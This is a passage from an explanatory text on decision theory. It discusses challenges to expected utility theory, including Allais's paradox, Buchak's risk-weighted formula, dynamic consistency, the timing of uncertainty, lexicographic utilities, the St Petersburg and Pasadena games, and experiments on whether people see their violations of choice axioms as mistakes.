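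Another defence of averaging is that it works well in the long run. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 40p and pays £1 for heads. The average gain is 10p, and someone who makes the bet 100 times has about a 97% chance of coming out ahead. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and repetition doesn't always help. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investment that pays back ten times the stake with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses everything. On average it doubles the investor's money. If she puts all her money into such an investment ten times in a row, her average final wealth is 1,024 times what she started with, but she has only about a one in ten million chance of having anything left.

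If she instead received a fresh £100,000 every year and never reinvested her winnings, she would have about an 89% chance of ending with at least the £1 million she could have saved. The difference is that a loss would no longer stop her from investing again. An investor who holds some money back so that she can invest again after a loss is cautious for the sake of later gains. Allais's choices are more puzzling because the player has no later rounds to save money for.

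### Weighting the worse possibilities more heavily

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She accepts that only one branch will happen, but a person has to choose the whole gamble before knowing which. Buchak thinks that person may reasonably care how bad the gamble's worst prize is and how widely its prizes are spread, even though these are not features of any single branch.

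Such a person needn't want anything different in any single future. In the textbook's version of Allais's problem, the draw takes place after the player's death and the money goes to her children, who never learn where it came from, so nobody can feel regret or disappointment about the result. She may still prefer the sure sum in one choice and the riskier gamble in the other.

To see how Buchak's theory works, we can write expected utility in a different way. List the outcomes from worst to best as O₁, …, Oₙ. The person is certain of getting at least the utility of O₁. For each further step up the list, add the improvement in utility times the probability of doing at least that well. This gives the usual average. Buchak applies a function r to those probabilities before multiplying:

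u(O₁) + r(P₂)[u(O₂) − u(O₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(Oₙ) − u(Oₙ₋₁)],

where P₂ is the probability of getting O₂ or better, and so on. The function r never falls as the probability rises, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(P) = P, the formula is expected utility. If r(P) = P², the person is cautious, because a half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2.

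| Gamble | Expected utility | Buchak's formula with r(P) = P² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.0200 |

With these utilities, an expected utility maximizer takes B and D. The cautious person takes A and D, as Allais's subjects often do. For her, raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

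The formula also affects how we measure utility. If this person finds some outcome exactly as good as an even chance of the best and the worst, the VNM method gives it a utility of 1/2. Buchak's formula gives it only 1/4, and the difference comes from the person's caution. This is the old worry about the man who preferred coffee to an even chance of tea or milk. Buchak's theory lets us separate how much he likes coffee from how much he dislikes risk, but only if we accept the formula and ask about enough gambles to find r as well as u.

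On her account, a person's ends determine u, and the person's beliefs determine the probabilities. The function r describes how far the person will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Attitudes to risk are therefore part of how people pursue their ends, and are neither ends nor means themselves. Followers of expected utility theory can reply that avoiding unnecessary risk is simply another end, and that it belongs in the description of the outcome just as regret and fairness did.

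### Drawing the ticket in two stages

A decision tree helps separate these interpretations. Suppose the organizers first announce only whether the number is between 12 and 100. If it is, the player gets $1 million in the generous game and nothing in the stingy game. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of winning $5 million.

Before the announcement, a plan to take the sure million amounts to A in the generous game and C in the stingy one. A plan to gamble amounts to B and D, respectively. Our cautious player therefore plans to take the million in the generous game and gamble in the stingy one. But if she gets to choose, the remaining tickets and prizes are the same in both games.

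The economist Peter Hammond argued in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. He assumed that an agent at any point in a tree chooses as she would if the tree began there, and that she chooses the same gambles from any two trees that offer the same ones. These assumptions imply independence. They rule out Allais's choices, A and D, because an agent who makes the same choice in both games after the announcement gets either A and C or B and D.

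If the cautious player considers only what can still happen, Buchak's formula gives the sure million a value of 1 and gives the gamble a value of (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she gambles in both games. In the generous game, she had planned not to gamble. Before the announcement, she would therefore pay a little to have that option removed, whereas an expected utility maximizer would never pay to lose an option.

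In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), Mark Machina replied that Hammond's argument is circular. Cutting off the part of the tree that didn't happen makes sense only if preferences over the rest don't depend on it, and people who make Allais's choices deny that. We don't expect someone to ignore last night's wine when deciding whether to have a glass tonight, even though that wine is gone. Machina thinks a risk that someone has already borne can matter in the same way. His player still considers the whole original tree after the announcement, so she takes the million in the generous game, gambles in the stingy one, and never wants to commit herself in advance.

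The reply clears her of inconsistency but doesn't explain why tickets that didn't come up should matter to her now. Perhaps she would hate to lose a million that had been as good as hers. In that case the two games end in different futures by her own standards, and her caution reflects an end that a ranking of futures can include. Or she may not care about anything like that, gamble in both games, and only wish beforehand that she wouldn't. Her caution is then neither an end, because no future contains anything she is trying to avoid, nor a means, because it doesn't protect anything she could use later. This second case fits Buchak's account best, but in it the player works against her own plans.

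She could avoid this by sticking to her plan just because she made it. She would then make the same choices as Machina's player, so even from her choices in the tree, we couldn't always tell which account is true of her.

### When the uncertainty ends

People can also care about when they find out. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether someone gets a prize in a year's time, and she can have the coin tossed now or on the day. She can't do anything useful with the news. Under the reduction condition, she should be indifferent between the two times, because only the final probabilities count.

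David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped that requirement in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). They kept independence for gambles that end on the same date but didn't let the agent merge gambles that end on different dates. Working backwards, their agent finds the expected utility of whatever remains uncertain next year, applies a further function to it, and averages over whatever she will learn this year.

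Suppose the prize is worth 1 next year, no prize is worth 0, and the further function squares these values. If the coin lands now, she averages 0² and 1² to get 1/2. If it lands next year, she averages 0 and 1 first and then squares the result to get 1/4, so she prefers to know now. If the function took square roots instead, the early toss would still be worth 1/2, but the late one would be worth about 0.71, so she would rather wait. If the function is a straight line, she is indifferent.

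People often want to know early because the knowledge is useful. Someone who knows whether she will have the money can plan her spending, just as the brother could choose the right drug once he had the test result. But a person at risk of an untreatable disease may not want a test, because she would rather have the years of hope. Those years are part of her future, so a ranking of complete futures can include them. The futures would have to be described in great detail, though, because a year with a 10% chance of the disease is different from a year with a 90% chance, even if she stays healthy in both.

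### Goods that no amount of another can outweigh

Continuity is a problem for people who think some things are infinitely more valuable than others. But someone can believe that no number of concerts could make up for losing a friend without violating it. Suppose the friend's survival is worth a million to her, and n concerts are worth n/(n + 1), which is always less than 1. She would never give up the friend for any number of concerts. But one concert is worth 1/2, so she would accept a risk of up to one in two million of losing her friend in exchange for one concert. Most people accept similar risks when they drive a friend to a concert.

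She violates continuity only if she would refuse every such risk, however small. Melvin Hausner showed in *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954) how to represent preferences like these, as long as they meet the other conditions. Each outcome gets an ordered series of utilities instead of just one. The agent compares the averages of the most important utility and moves to the next only if those averages are exactly equal, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if their first letters match.

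| Plan | Chance that the friend survives | Average number of concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.999999 | 0 |
| Go out | 0.999998 | 1,000 |

On Hausner's representation, someone who puts the friend first stays at home. A gamble is still worth the average of its branches, but each gamble now has two averages, and the second matters only when the first averages are tied, which almost never happens. As with Ada's promise, giving the friend a large finite value probably describes most people's preferences better.

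Using a second standard only to break ties is more attractive when a possibility has probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dart with an infinitely fine point, which has probability zero of hitting the exact centre of a board. Someone offers a deal in which the player pays $100 if it does, and nothing changes hands otherwise. Accepting and refusing have the same expected utility, which seems to imply indifference, even though refusing can't turn out worse and could turn out better. Kenny Easwaran suggests that expected utility doesn't settle such ties and that we can use this further reason to break them.

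### Gambles with no upper limit

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. If every dollar adds the same utility, the expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. A player should then give up any sum of money for the game, and even for a one in a billion chance of playing it. Continuity fails again, because no chance of playing, however small, is only as good as a sure million. The VNM theorem avoids the problem by allowing only a finite number of outcomes in each lottery.

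Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about having an unlimited bank. If the bank can pay at most $1,048,576, the prize for the twentieth toss, the game is worth only $21. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek answer that unlimited utilities are at least conceivable, even if nobody has them.

The answer has more force for complete futures than for money. Someone might think that every additional happy life makes a future better by the same amount, and the number of possible lives isn't limited the way a money prize is limited by a bank's funds. She can avoid the uncomfortable result of infinite expected utilities by putting a ceiling on how good a future can be, but then a billion more happy lives add almost nothing to a future near the ceiling, which is uncomfortable too.

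Nover and Hájek also invented a game with no expected utility at all. In their Pasadena game, the player wins $2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, loses $2 if it comes on the second, wins $8/3 on the third, loses $4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which comes to about 0.69. But the sum depends on the order of the terms. If we take two losses after every win, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which comes to about 0.35, and other orders give any total we like. Nothing about the game makes one order correct.

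Their Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game in every branch. It is obviously better, but we can't show this by comparing the games' averages, because neither game has one. Mark Colyvan proposes averaging the differences between two gambles' payoffs in each branch, instead of taking the difference between their averages. Here the difference is always a dollar, so this method ranks Altadena higher. The two methods agree for ordinary gambles, which suggests that comparing gambles branch by branch may be more basic than comparing their averages.

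### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Savage thought his choices were a mistake, while Allais thought the same choices were reasonable. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to find out which view people take of their own choices. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of choice, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, participants could let it make a later choice for them or choose for themselves. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C rather than A". On average, about 85% accepted the real rules and about 10% accepted the opposites.

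The participants then chose between lotteries that tend to make people violate the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, which is not a significant difference. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and let them drop the rule, change their choices, or leave the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people.

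| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The top row seems to support Savage. People who resolved a conflict usually changed their choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is much weaker for independence. Online, people brought their choices into line with independence no more often than with its opposite, a rule hardly anyone would defend. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did each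 about equally often. We would expect the reverse if careful thought made independence more convincing.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with correction rates of 21% for the rule and 7% for its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, or may not see how it applies to their choices, since it involves gambles within gambles.

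Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly opposites had made the real rules look better, so they left them out. They also showed gambles side by side so that people could see what they might regret. Under one of the rules, branch independence, changing a prize that two gambles share should not change which one a person prefers. Allais's choices break this rule. Only 40% of the 237 participants accepted it, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment. Across four rules, about a quarter of the behaviour patterns were violations with a clear interpretation. In about 70% of these, people kept their choices and rejected the rule.

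Their design may be biased in the opposite direction, because they chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. Together, the two experiments suggest that how much people endorse a condition depends a good deal on how they encounter it. A person may form her considered opinion of independence during the experiment, as she does her selling price for a bet.

### How often people make Allais's choices

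The choices are also sensitive to presentation. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. It appears most reliably when the prizes are very large and hypothetical. In one experiment by John Conlisk with hypothetical prizes of $1 million and $5 million, 44% of 236 people made Allais's choices, 7% violated expected utility in the opposite direction, and the rest were consistent with it. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 people violated expected utility in either direction.

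The violation's frequency also depends on the probabilities and prizes in the gambles. Between A and B, Allais moved eleven chances in a hundred from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. When experimenters split the chances evenly between the top prize and nothing, the opposite violation tends to become more common. Allais's pattern is also stronger when the middle prize is nearly as large as the top one. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, find that experimental design also affects a related violation, in which people switch to a riskier gamble when all the chances of winning shrink in proportion.

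This counts against treating Allais's choices as evidence of a fixed human attitude to risk, but it doesn't support expected utility. Violations of independence in either direction conflict with the theory, and small prizes may give people little reason to be cautious. People may also violate independence without having a considered view about risk. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) reports that both humans and monkeys violate it over a wide range of probabilities, and that some of the human violations resemble those of the monkeys.

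Allais's pattern also becomes much less common when people see the gambles in stages instead of as a list of final probabilities. They may be considering only what can still happen, as Hammond recommended, or they may find gambles in stages easier to understand, as Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest.
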